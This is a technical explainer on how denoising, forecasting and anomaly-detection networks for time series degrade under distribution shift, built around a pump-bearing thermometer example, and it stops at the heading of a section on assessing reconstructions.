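# Reliability of neural networks under distribution shift in signal and time-series tasks

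## Three tasks and the ways their data can change

People use neural networks to remove noise from recordings, forecast quantities such as electricity demand, and monitor machines for faults. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit past examples. If the data it receives later follow a different probability distribution from the training data, there is a distribution shift, and the accuracy that developers measured on past data may no longer hold. Shifts are common because sensors age, seasons change and crews repair machines. The network still produces output in the same format after a shift, and the output may show no sign of a problem.

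One invented example can illustrate most of the definitions. A thermometer on a pump bearing in a chemical plant takes one reading an hour. When the pump is running normally, the temperature varies around 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

### The tasks

In denoising, each reading is y = x + n, where x is the true temperature and n is an error. The network receives a window of y and estimates x. Training needs pairs of noisy and clean signals, which engineers often make by adding artificial noise to clean recordings. They then adjust the network's parameters to minimize the average squared difference between its estimate and x. In service, x is unknown, so the network's errors normally go unseen.

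Forecasting needs no clean copy, because later values in the series serve as the targets. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write a forecaster as a function from the last L values, the context window, to the next H values, the horizon. Each training pair consists of two adjacent stretches of the same history, and the usual loss is again the squared error. Many current forecasters return quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. For quantile q, the loss is q for each degree by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − q for each degree by which it falls short. For the 0.9 quantile, a forecast one degree too low therefore adds nine times as much loss as one a degree too high. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series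 Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the targets arrive after a delay equal to the horizon, so the newest labelled data can describe conditions that have already passed.

An anomaly detector assigns a score to each window of data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Labelled faults are scarce, so developers usually train the network on normal data with a substitute task. In the reconstruction version, the network rebuilds its input window, and the score is the mean squared difference between the two. In the forecasting version, which *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines formally, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the observed values. Both versions rely on the network making larger errors on abnormal data than on normal data. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*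 (2025) classifies the vast majority of detectors as reconstruction-based, but adds that when a series changes quickly, forecasting may react more strongly to readings that are abnormal only in context.

The threshold also comes from past data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of the training scores. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests, among other rules, an alarm at three standard deviations of the training errors, which gives about 0.27% false alarms if the errors are Gaussian. On the hourly thermometer, the percentile rule would produce a little more than one false alarm a day, and the three-sigma rule about two a month. Both rates assume that normal scores have the same distribution in service as in training.

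### Measuring error and fitting a network

The two most common measures of forecast error are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE). For N errors e₁ … e_N, the MAE is (1/N) Σ|eᵢ| and the MSE is (1/N) Σeᵢ². If four forecasts each miss by 1 °C, the MAE and MSE are both 1. If three are exact and the fourth misses by 4 °C, the MAE is still 1 but the MSE is 4. Minimising MSE therefore favours many small errors over a few large ones.

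Denoising papers often use the signal-to-noise ratio instead. It is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, expressed in decibels as 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise). Power here is the variance around the usual level. If the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C and the signal has one of 2 °C, the power ratio is 4, or about 6 decibels. After cleaning, P_noise is the power of the remaining error.

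Fitting a model means choosing the parameters with the smallest average loss on past examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Users, however, care about the expected loss on future data. Huang and colleagues state the standard bound, in which the expected loss under a distribution P is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most the average loss on the sample plus a margin ε. The bound requires the examples to be independent draws from P, and it covers future data only if they also come from P. Time series violate independence even when the distribution stays the same. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so a year of hourly readings carries much less information than 8,760 independent ones.

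A failure of the second condition is worse. If every training window lies between 54 °C and 66 °C, two settings of the parameters can give identical outputs on all of those windows and differ by any amount at 75 °C. Their training losses are equal, so the training data provide no basis for choosing between them, and the behaviour at 75 °C depends on the network's design and chance details of the fitting procedure. That behaviour may be sensible, but the training loss is not evidence that it is.

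Huang and colleagues restate a bound by Germain and colleagues, in which a classifier's error on new data is at most its error on old data plus three terms. The first term grows with the complexity of the fitted model. The second compares how much pairs of plausible models disagree on new inputs and on old ones, which an engineer can measure without correct answers. The third covers changes in the relation between input and target, and nobody can estimate it without correct answers for the new data, so the whole bound can't be computed from the inputs alone.

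### Kinds of change

A stationary series keeps its statistical properties over time. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) lists the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation (how strongly each value depends on earlier ones) as properties that change in a non-stationary series. The bearing temperature is roughly stationary while the pump's load stays steady from month to month, but not if the load gradually rises.

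For a model with input X and target y, the joint distribution splits into p(X), how often each input occurs, and p(y|X), how likely each target is given an input. Covariate shift changes p(X) but not p(y|X). For example, the plant might start running the pump at high load more often, so that hot windows, once rare, become common, but what follows them stays the same. Concept drift changes p(y|X). If a crew fits a stronger cooling fan, a window that used to precede a hot afternoon now precedes a mild one. Because the windows themselves may look ordinary, methods for this kind of drift typically rely on feedback about the model's accuracy, as Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) observe in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*.

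Papers name these changes differently. Gama and colleagues call any change in the joint distribution "concept drift" and distinguish "virtual" drift, a change in p(X), from "real" drift, a change in p(y|X). Zhao and colleagues use "temporal shift" for a change in the marginal distributions alone, while *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists "distributional shift" as a name for a change in p(y|X) only. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines covariate shift and concept drift as above and adds label shift, a change in how often each target value occurs. For example, an anomaly detector monitoring a pump would encounter label shift if faults became more frequent as the pump aged.

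Real events can be hard to classify even with agreed definitions. Huang and colleagues give sensor replacement as an example of covariate shift, but that seems right only for some targets. Suppose a model predicts product quality from the bearing thermometer, and the new thermometer reads 3 °C higher than the old one. The product has not changed, but a reading of 63 °C now means what 60 °C used to mean, so p(y|X) has changed, which is concept drift by the strict definition.

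Changes also differ in their timing:

- **Abrupt.** A technician swaps the thermometer for one with a different calibration, and the readings jump within the hour. Gama and colleagues use nearly this case.
- **Gradual.** In everyday use the word covers any slow change, such as a thermometer that wears out and loses accuracy month by month. Specialists call that one incremental. They keep "gradual" for a transition in which old and new conditions alternate, as when the plant tries a new coolant on some days and goes back to the old one on others, until only the new one remains.
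- **Recurring.** The pump idles every weekend and the weekday pattern returns on Monday. Each such condition with its own pattern is a regime. A network trained on a full year has data from every season, but for one trained from April to September the first winter is new.

Gama and colleagues do not count a single implausible reading, or outlier, as drift, because the model does not need to adapt to it. An anomaly detector should still flag it. However, the first reading after an abrupt shift looks exactly like an outlier, and the two can be distinguished only by readings from the following hours.

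In denoising, either the signal x or the noise n in the reading y = x + n can change. The best linear denoiser for a single reading moves it towards the usual level of 60 °C. Its estimate is 60 + w(y − 60), where w = σₓ² / (σₓ² + σₙ²) is the signal's share of the total variance. If the standard deviation is 2 °C for the signal and 1 °C for the noise, w is 0.8 and the mean squared error is 0.8 °C².

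Suppose a new motor nearby doubles the noise to 2 °C. The old weight then gives an error of 2.72, while the best weight for the new conditions, 0.5, gives 2. If instead the noise stays the same and the bearing's own swings double to 4 °C, the old weight gives 1.28, while the best possible is 0.94. In both cases the error is 36% above that of the best linear denoiser. With more noise, the old weight leaves extra jitter in the output. With larger swings, it flattens them, which matters much more to someone looking for overheating. Neither case is a pure covariate shift, because the best estimate for a given reading depends on both variances.

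### Time-series foundation models

Until recently, a forecaster was usually trained for one dataset. A time-series foundation model is a forecaster pretrained on many series from different fields, which users then apply to new series without further training. This is called "zero-shot" use. The model's parameters stay fixed, and its only information about the new series is the recent history in its context window. The same models are also used to detect anomalies. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) describes scores that combine a model's forecast deviations across time steps and quantiles.

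The newest family is Timestral, from the French company Mistral, with four models of 5 million to 209 million parameters. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the largest ranks first among pretrained zero-shot models on the three main public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. It displaced Google Research's *TimesFM-3*, released at the end of August 2026. Amazon's Chronos-2, from Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), is about a year older but came second on fev-bench in a September comparison by a rival developer, The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026). That comparison also covers IBM's Granite-PatchTST-FM, Datadog's Toto 2.0 and NXAI's TiRex-2. In its GIFT-Eval results, the top five models are within 5% of each other in scaled absolute error. The best, TimesFM-3, has about two thirds of the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last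 season's values.

Broad pretraining makes it more likely, but not certain, that the training data included something resembling the pump. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* that the pretraining distribution usually differs from the data encountered in use, for instance in noise level, time resolution or non-stationary behaviour. A benchmark average over dozens of datasets also doesn't show how well the model will perform on a particular bearing after a repair.

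### One level shift in all three tasks

Suppose the readings jump by b = 10 °C from one hour to the next and stay at the new level, fluctuating around it as before. Either the bearing is hotter or someone has fitted a thermometer that reads too high. We can calculate the consequences exactly for simple linear models, and a trained network can behave like any of them.

For denoising, we compare the denoiser above, with w = 0.8, to a moving average, which has no built-in level and passes b through unchanged. For forecasting, we assume that each hour's departure from the usual level is on average 0.9 times the previous hour's. A forecaster with 60 °C fixed in its parameters then errs by b(1 − 0.9ʰ) at h hours ahead, because it keeps predicting a return to the old level. A second forecaster subtracts the mean of its context window before forecasting and adds it back afterwards, a simple form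 of instance normalisation. For detection, one detector scores the distance from 60 °C and the other scores the fixed-level forecaster's one-hour forecast error, both with three-sigma thresholds. We leave out measurement noise for the forecasters and detectors.

| Model | Bearing 10 °C hotter | Thermometer 10 °C too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoiser with fixed level | 2 °C too low | 8 °C too high |
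| Moving-average denoiser | no added error | 10 °C too high |
| Forecaster with fixed level | 1 °C too low at one hour, 9.2 °C at a day | same, against later readings |
| Forecaster with window mean | no added error once the window lies wholly after the jump | same |
| Detector, distance from 60 °C | alarm in 98% of hours | same, all false |
| Detector, forecast error | alarm at the jump, then in 3.2% of hours | same, all false |

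The gap between the two forecasters appears in real data too. Berthelier and colleagues trained one network design to forecast a day of electricity consumption from the previous week's hourly readings, and tested it on new customers and later dates. The mean squared error was 23.55 when they normalized the data with a single mean and scale from the training set, and 0.93 when they used each window's own mean and scale. They also point out that the second method must fail on a signal with a ceiling. If the pump cuts out at 75 °C, a window near 60 °C and an otherwise identical window near 70 °C lead to different later values, but subtracting the mean turns both windows into the same input.

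Which detector is better depends on the cause of the jump. If the bearing is overheating, the distance score correctly keeps the alarm on, while the forecast score gives one clear alarm that an operator could dismiss as an outlier. If the thermometer was changed, the distance score makes the detector useless until somebody resets it, while the forecast score gives a false alarm at the jump and then about five a week.

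## Why denoisers fail on unfamiliar noise and signals

In that comparison, when the bearing was actually hotter, the denoiser with a fixed level pulled its reading 2 °C back towards the old temperature. Training on squared error produces this pull without anyone designing it, and neural networks trained the same way have a more complicated version of it.

### Squared error leads to an average

Many different clean signals x can lie behind the same noisy reading y. For any denoiser f, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

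E[(x − f(y))²] = E[Var(x|y)] + E[(E[x|y] − f(y))²]

The first part comes from the spread of clean signals that can produce the same reading, and no denoiser can reduce it. The second part vanishes only if f(y) equals the conditional mean E[x|y], the average clean signal given the reading. Training therefore moves the network towards that average. If the noise is independent of the signal, Bayes' rule weights each candidate x in proportion to p(x) · pₙ(y − x), where p(x) is how common the signal is and pₙ(y − x) is how common the noise that would explain the reading is. Both probabilities are those of the training data. After training, they are fixed in the network's parameters, so the network processes every later reading in the same way.

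Suppose a bearing's clean temperature in the training data was either 58 °C or 62 °C, equally often, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 °C. For a reading of 61 °C, the denoiser gives 62 °C a weight of 0.98 and estimates 61.9 °C. If the bearing later heats up to 75 °C, the denoiser estimates 62 °C, because a weighted average of 58 and 62 can't be higher than 62.

*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the denoiser that minimizes squared error for a finite set of training images. Without further constraints, its output is a weighted average of whole training images, and at very low noise it returns the nearest one. Convolutional networks compute each output pixel from a small patch around it and use the same rule everywhere. Under those two constraints, the best denoiser builds its output from patches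 of many different training images. Trained networks come fairly close to this constrained denoiser.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this formula with three network designs trained on 10,000 small images. The outputs agreed to about 25 decibels or better in peak signal-to-noise ratio, which means the typical difference was about 5.6% of the full brightness range or less. When the noise was strong, a network trained on faces also stayed close to the formula on photographs of other things. The agreement was weaker at low noise, where a new image lies far from every training example. Each output value in the formula is an average of training values, so it can't exceed the highest of them, but a network may not follow the formula on inputs far from its training data.

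### A fixed gain under changed conditions

For Gaussian noise, the conditional mean has a compact form called Tweedie's formula, which Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, uses to interpret a denoising network:

E[x|y] = y + σₙ² · d/dy log p(y)

Here p(y) is the density of noisy readings. The second term moves each reading towards more common ones, and further if the noise variance σₙ² is larger. For the pump bearing, with a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the readings are Gaussian around 60 °C with variance 5. The correction is then −(y − 60)/5, which gives the denoiser 60 + 0.8(y − 60) from the previous section. Engineers call the factor w = 0.8 the gain.

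This denoiser's error has two sources. It shrinks real swings by a fraction 1 − w, which adds (1 − w)²σₓ² to the error, and it lets through a fraction w of the noise, which adds w²σₙ². These two terms account for the errors already quoted for louder noise and larger swings. The last row adds the case of a quieter sensor.

| Conditions in service | Lost signal | Remaining noise | Error at gain 0.8 | Best gain | Best error |
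| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Noise variance 4 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Signal variance 16 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Noise variance 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

If w* is the best gain for the new conditions, the excess error is (w − w*)²(σₓ² + σₙ²). As a share of the best error, it depends only on the new ratio of signal to noise variance, which is why all three fourfold changes in the table give an error 36% above the best. With the quieter sensor, the total error falls, so users would see an improvement, but half of the remaining error now comes from signal that the denoiser removed. A change in level increases the error much more. The 10 °C rise adds 0.04 × 100 = 4 to the squared error, raising it from 0.80 to 4.80.

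The readings alone may not reveal which change has happened. Suppose their variance rises from 5 to 8. If the noise variance went from 1 to 4, the penalty is 36%, but if the signal variance went from 4 to 7, it is only 5%. A histogram of the readings looks the same in both cases. The order of the readings helps: if the true temperature moves slowly, half the mean squared difference between neighbouring readings is close to the noise variance. (Given that variance, Stein's unbiased risk estimate can put a figure on the error without clean signals.)

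In *Beyond Fixed Inference*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate the noise level in an image from differences within blocks of two by two pixels, then use it to set the starting point and step sizes of a multi-step denoiser. They argue that a fixed setting leaves artefacts when the noise is much stronger than in training, and smooths away fine detail when it is much weaker. However, an estimate based on differences between neighbouring values counts any fast change in the signal as noise.

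### Signals outside the training subspace

A real denoiser works on a whole window of readings, and clean windows usually vary in far fewer ways than their length allows. For example, a day of hourly temperatures has 24 values, but if every clean day in training is a constant level plus a sinusoid with a 24-hour period, three numbers describe each day: the level and the amplitudes of a sine and a cosine. All such days form a three-dimensional subspace of the 24-dimensional space of windows.

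Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023), in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, analyse linear denoisers for data of this kind. The denoiser is a matrix W fitted to N noisy windows of length d, whose clean versions span an r-dimensional subspace. Now take two distributions of clean test signals inside that subspace, with the same noise. For N larger than d, the denoiser's expected squared errors on the two differ by at most

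r · η⁴ / (c s² + η²)² · ‖Δ‖

plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/N. Here η² is the noise energy per training window and c is d/N. The number s is the smallest singular value of the clean training data within the subspace, so it measures how much the training signals varied in their least varied direction. Δ is the change in the signals' second moments (covariance plus squared mean), and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

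For one direction, the fraction reduces to (1 − w)². In the pump example, raising the signal variance from 4 to 16 therefore increases the error by 0.04 × 12 = 0.48, which matches the table. The bound becomes much weaker if the training signals hardly varied in some direction. With a training variance of 0.25 in that direction and a noise variance of 1, the gain w is only 0.2, and the same increase of 12 raises the error by 0.64 × 12 = 7.68. The bound compares the old denoiser's errors on two kinds of signal, so it doesn't measure how much better a retrained denoiser would do.

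A signal can also leave the subspace altogether. Write it as x = u + v, with u inside the subspace and v at right angles to it. Every output of W is a combination of clean training signals and therefore lies inside the subspace, so

‖x − Wx‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖u − Wx‖²

The denoiser loses all of v, the unfamiliar component, even when there is no noise. If the bearing overheats by 10 °C for one hour, the daily wave closest to that spike rises only 1.25 °C at its peak, so at least 87.5% of the spike's energy disappears. The second term contains Wv, the part of v that turns into familiar-looking signal, which is one way a denoiser can produce a hallucination.

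The triangle inequality also gives an upper limit: the root error ‖x − Wx‖ is at most ‖u − Wu‖ + ‖I − W‖ · ‖v‖, where I is the identity matrix and ‖I − W‖ is the largest factor by which I − W can stretch a vector. Kausik and colleagues state a bound on the squared error that grows with the square of the distance from the subspace. Squaring the triangle inequality also produces a term proportional to the distance itself, which their bound omits, so the root form is safer when the distance is small.

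The theory was tested by fitting linear denoisers to one collection of photographs and applying them to two others. When all the images were first projected onto the same subspace, the predicted errors were within 1% of the measured ones on average. The gap was larger on the original images, which only roughly fit a subspace. The experiments also confirmed that the error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the window length, even under distribution shift. The bounds don't carry over directly to neural networks, whose matrix W changes from input to input.

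### Networks without additive constants

That changing matrix can be written exactly for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Each input turns some units on and leaves the others off. With this pattern fixed, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is A(y)y + b(y), where A(y) is a matrix and b(y) is the combined effect of all the constants in its layers. The pump denoiser 60 + 0.8(y − 60) equals 0.8y + 12, where the constant, 12 °C, comes from the usual temperature in the training data.

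Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, found that b(y) in image denoisers was small for noise levels within the training range but grew very rapidly beyond it, while accuracy fell sharply. They trained four network designs with and without the constants on 400 photographs with Gaussian noise, and tested them on 68 others. The versions without constants, called "bias-free", worked well outside their training range, where the ordinary versions did badly. In one example, networks trained on noise with standard deviations up to 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, were given an image with noise of 90. The ordinary network's output was still badly degraded, while the bias-free network matched the best denoisers of the time.

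Without constants, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. The proof is short: matrix multiplication has this property, and so does a ReLU, because scaling a number by α doesn't change its sign. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, write the consequence for a network F and noise of size λ as

F(x + λn) = λ · F(x/λ + n)

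Denoising a signal under strong noise is then the same problem as denoising a fainter signal under standard noise. This helps if the training data include faint signals, as photographs with varied contrast do.

A denoiser can scale its output with its input and still handle stronger noise badly. With temperatures measured from 60 °C, the pump denoiser multiplies the reading by 0.8 and adds no constant, yet its squared error more than triples when the noise's standard deviation doubles. The bias-free networks do better because A(y) adapts to the noise. Mohan and colleagues found that as the noise grew, their networks averaged over larger areas and kept fewer independent features of the image. The networks' squared error therefore rose in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, whereas with a fixed gain, the squared error from noise rises with the square of the standard deviation. It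 is less clear why the networks keep adapting so far beyond the training range. Mohan and colleagues conclude only that the constants prevent this and that removing them allows it. Removing the constants did not help with new levels of blur.

Scale equivariance also requires a signal with a meaningful zero. A photograph at half brightness is still plausible, but halving the reading from a pump that normally runs at 60 °C gives 30 °C, which is outside its normal operation. A bias-free denoiser for such a sensor has to subtract a baseline first. Some forecasting models do this with instance normalisation, which makes them affine equivariant.

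Zhang and Guo compared a plain network of convolutions and ReLUs with recent designs that lack the scaling property. On Gaussian noise, the plain network reached 32.85 decibels, against 32.99 for a transformer-based network called Xformer. On a mixture of speckle and Poisson noise, which both depend on image brightness, it reached 21.67, against 17.89 for Xformer. But GRL, another network without the property, reached 21.19, so other design features matter too. Their theoretical argument for noise that varies across an image also has a gap, because they treat the noise level at each pixel as a separate scaling factor, while the property covers only one factor for the whole image. Since a convolution mixes neighbouring pixels, the argument is at best approximate, and most accurate where the noise level changes slowly.

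Markou trained a small bias-free network, one without additive constants, on noise levels up to 64. The network has 0.82 million parameters. At a noise level of 200, 3.1 times the training maximum, it raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels. The remaining error is about a tenth of the brightness range, so the images are usable but far from clean. The ratio of 3.1 overstates the extrapolation because Markou clips the noisy images at black and white. This reduces the typical input error from 200 brightness levels to about 109, roughly twice the typical error at the top of the training range. The experiment doesn't include an otherwise identical network with additive constants, so it can't show how much of the result comes from removing them.

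According to Markou, a single standard normalisation layer destroys the scaling property, and the property holds only after training, once the network's running statistics are fixed. *Net2Net* (2025) relies on it to meet one condition of regularisation by denoising, a method that puts a denoiser inside an iterative solver. But the scaling property alone does not guarantee that this method converges. The convergence guarantees also assume that the matrix of the denoiser's responses is symmetric, and in Markou's network it was strongly asymmetric.

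### Tests on audio, spectroscopy, heart and seismic signals

Most of this evidence comes from images, but one comparison on audio tested clipping, in which a recorder cuts off every peak above its maximum. In *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data*, Sechaud, Jacques and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clipped recordings alone to restore one-second pieces of music. The ratio of signal to remaining distortion averaged 10.48 decibels for networks without additive constants and 9.27 for networks with them, compared with 4.84 for the unprocessed recordings. The 1.21-decibel gain from removing the constants is modest, since results varied by two to three decibels between recordings.

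Sechaud and colleagues also changed the signals. On music alone, a network trained on pairs of clipped and clean music reached 11.69 decibels, against 10.48 for a network that needed no clean recordings. The order reversed on a test set of music and voice, which no longer matched the clean examples: the first network reached 10.94 decibels and the second 11.92. However, the second network's training data included the clipped versions of the test recordings, an advantage that a deployed system may lack.

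In *Denoising Neural Networks for Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy*, Klein, Day and colleagues (2022) changed noise and signal separately. Magnetic resonance spectroscopy identifies substances from faint, quickly decaying radio signals. They built eight datasets from simulated signals, combining two kinds of noise (white noise and interference recorded in a laboratory), two frequency bands and two ranges of noise strength. Each dataset had 6,000 training signals and 2,000 test signals. They scored perfect recovery as 100 and an output of no signal as 0. Under weak noise, the best type of network scored above 99 on every dataset. Under strong noise, it scored between 82 and 86, while the best traditional method scored between 58 and 68.

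When Klein and colleagues replaced one kind of noise with the other, performance did not noticeably suffer. When they trained on frequencies near 0 Hz and tested at 300 Hz, the error rose. This fits the subspace argument. The training frequencies lay within 150 Hz of the centre, so a network could reach a low loss by suppressing everything outside that band. This would remove most unfamiliar noise, but also a signal at 300 Hz. The evidence is limited because they tried only two kinds of noise and the paper describes the effects of these shifts without giving scores. They also trained groups of networks and checked whether disagreement within a group revealed the shift. It did under weak noise but not under strong noise, where users would need the warning more.

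Unfamiliar noise does more harm in speech. *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement* (2025) describes it as a common cause of failure for networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean recordings. A likely reason is that speech covers a wide range of frequencies and changes quickly, so a network can't recognise it by one narrow band, and that background voices share most of its features.

One response is to keep assumptions about the noise out of the trained parameters. In *Diffusion-based Frameworks for Unsupervised Speech Enhancement*, Ayilo, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) use clean speech to train a diffusion model, which generates signals by removing noise in many small steps. One version fits a simple noise model to each new recording, while another learns the noise from examples in advance. The learned-noise version was the best of the methods trained without pairs when the test conditions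 matched the training data. Under mismatched conditions, the version that fitted the noise to each recording did better, and it lost less accuracy than several networks trained on pairs. In terms of the conditional mean, that version keeps the learned p(x) but re-estimates pₙ, so it protects against new noise but not new kinds of speech.

Diffusion models that do train on pairs also seem to handle new conditions better. *Dual-View Predictive Diffusion* (2026) trained several speech models on one dataset and tested them on four others with new speakers, noises and echoes. The diffusion models did better on nearly all the tests than networks that predict the clean signal in one step. For heart recordings, *TFCDiff* (2025) trained a diffusion model on artificially added noise and tested it on recordings with real muscle noise, where it still outperformed the methods it was compared with. These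 comparisons show which model works better on the new data, but they don't measure how much accuracy each model lost.

Extra information about the signal can help too, if the denoiser can extract it from a noisy recording. Ruipérez-Campillo, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *Cyclostationary Phase Conditioning for Medical Time Series Diffusion*, give a denoiser an estimate of where each moment falls within the heartbeat or a similar cycle. The results improved substantially when the estimate came from a trained estimator, but when it came from a classical detector using the same corrupted recordings, they were no better than with no estimate.

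Seismologists often have no clean version of a field recording, so they judge many tests by eye. *Learning from Imperfect Labels* (2025) trained on recordings from a fibre-optic cable at a site in Utah and tested on one from Groß Schönebeck in Germany, which contains a zigzag noise absent from the training data. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pre-Trained Vision Foundation Models* (2026) used the same two sites and reports that amplitudes in the German data vary by about three orders of magnitude. On a separate land survey from China, a fine-tuned network visibly failed without further adjustment. The study's own method handled the survey by updating itself on the new data, a form of test-time adaptation.

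Broad pretraining is the other main approach. *A Review of Deep-learning-based Seismic Data Denoising and Its Promising Paradigm Shift* (2026) presents a model pretrained on a large body of clean seismic data and then trained on labelled examples of noise. The model did better than two conventional networks on four kinds of field noise, using a tenth of their labelled data. Adapting to a known kind of noise therefore takes less labelled data, but engineers still have to notice that the noise has changed and collect examples of it.

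## Invented details in denoised and reconstructed signals

A denoiser can return a clean, realistic signal containing a peak, a word or a lesion that the true signal lacks. This error, called a hallucination, is harder to see than flaws such as residual noise or a flattened peak. Liang, Cassayre and colleagues (2022) use the word more broadly in *Image Denoising with Control over Deep Network Hallucination*, for any information that comes from a network's training and not from the observed data. By that definition nearly every good denoiser hallucinates, because it outperforms a simple filter by filling in likely details. Those details are wrong when the training data are a poor guide to the new signal, but the output can look equally clean whether they are right or wrong.

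### Several signals behind one measurement

Suppose the plant's data logger saves space by storing only the average of each pair of hourly temperatures, and each stored average has an error below 0.5 °C. The pump has three normal patterns: the temperature rises from 56 to 64 °C, falls from 64 to 56 °C, or stays at 66 °C. A network has to recover both temperatures from the stored average. An average of 66.1 °C fits only the steady pattern, but an average of 60.2 °C fits the rising and falling patterns equally well.

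Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, write such a measurement as y = f(x) + e. The forward model f describes how the instrument turns a signal x into a measurement, and the error e has a size below some limit ε. The feasible set of y contains every realistic signal that could have produced it:

F_y = {x in M : ‖y − f(x)‖ < ε}

Here M is the set of all realistic signals. The diameter of F_y is the largest distance between two of its members, and the worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements. If we measure distance by the larger of the two hourly differences, the diameter is 8 °C for a stored average of 60.2 and zero for an average of 66.1. The logger's worst-case kernel size is therefore 8 °C.

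Any single answer for 60.2 is wrong by at least 4 °C for one of the two patterns. More generally, no method can have a worst-case error below half the kernel size. A constant 60 °C would achieve this minimum, but the pump never holds a constant 60 °C.

A network's answer depends on its training. If the temperature rose in nine out of ten ambiguous training examples, a network trained on squared error returns the conditional mean, 56.8 then 63.2 °C. If the temperature really fell, this apparent rise is wrong by 7.2 °C in both hours. A generative model, which learns to sample realistic signals, would return the exact rising pattern in about nine samples out of ten. If a new production schedule then makes falling temperatures the more common case, the stored averages look the same as before, so no check on the network's inputs can reveal this concept drift.

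### What the feasible set permits and forces

Iagaru and colleagues call any method that turns y back into a signal a decoder. A decoder φ transfers a false detail d of size η to a true signal x if x + d is realistic and, for every error e in some chosen set,

‖φ(f(x) + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ η ≤ ‖φ(f(x) + e) − x‖

It must also return exactly x + d for at least one of those errors. For the logger, x could be the falling pattern and d could be the change of −8 and +8 °C that turns it into the rising pattern.

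Most of the results assume that the decoder's outputs are realistic and consistent, meaning that f applied to the output matches y to within ε. A consistent decoder can invent only details that the instrument barely registers, because f maps both the true signal and the output to within ε of y, so their noiseless measurements differ by at most 2ε. Both signals also belong to the same feasible set, so the invented detail can't be larger than the kernel size.

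Iagaru and colleagues also prove that, for details at least twice as large as η, a false detail appears if and only if the decoder is too accurate on the signal that really contains it. If x and x + d can produce the same measurement, a decoder that reliably recovers x + d will also return x + d when the true signal is x. An engineer can test for this without knowing the true signal by simulating noisy measurements of a suspicious output and checking whether the decoder returns the same output again. The engineer also needs to find a realistic alternative signal without the detail, and can't tell from the test which of the two is true.

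Smaller inventions are unavoidable for many decoders. For any η below half the diameter of the feasible set F_y, a consistent decoder will transfer some false detail of size η if its outputs for y all lie within η of one another. This happens because F_y has two members more than 2η apart, and a tight cluster of outputs can't be close to both. Every consistent decoder that gives a single answer meets this condition. A decoder also meets it if it is too stable, meaning that its output moves by at most η under any admissible error. Adding noise during training to make a network more stable therefore doesn't prevent hallucinations.

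For plain denoising, f(x) = x, and the upper limit can be very loose. In a 24-hour window with a noise standard deviation of 1 °C, the error typically has a length of √24, or about 4.9. If ε is 4.9, the feasible set can contain two signals that differ by almost 9.8 °C in a single hour, with the reading halfway between them. For Gaussian noise, an error of 4.9 standard deviations in a given hour has a probability of about one in a million, but the feasible set allows it because ε limits only the overall length of the error.

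### Guarantees after a shift

The upper limit depends on knowing f, ε and M, and each kind of shift can break one of these assumptions. Suppose a worn bearing's temperature starts to swing from 54 to 66 °C, a pattern outside the pump's three normal ones. The logger still stores about 60 °C. If the decoder returns the falling pattern, its output is consistent and realistic by the old standards, but it is wrong by 10 °C, which exceeds the kernel size of 8 °C.

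A change in the instrument can be worse. If a new thermometer reads 6 °C too high, a true rise from 56 to 64 °C produces a stored average of 66 °C. Only the steady pattern fits, so the feasible set has a diameter of zero and there is no ambiguity under the old model, but the answer is wrong by 10 °C in the first hour. A consistency check doesn't catch the error because it uses the old f. Louder noise invalidates ε. If errors can reach 4 °C, a stored average of 63 °C fits all three patterns and the kernel size rises from 8 to 10 °C.

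The lower limit stays valid under more of these changes. New signals and larger errors can only add members to a feasible set, so the worst-case error is still at least half the old diameter, as long as the old patterns can still occur. A change in f can invalidate both limits.

### Assessing a reconstruction

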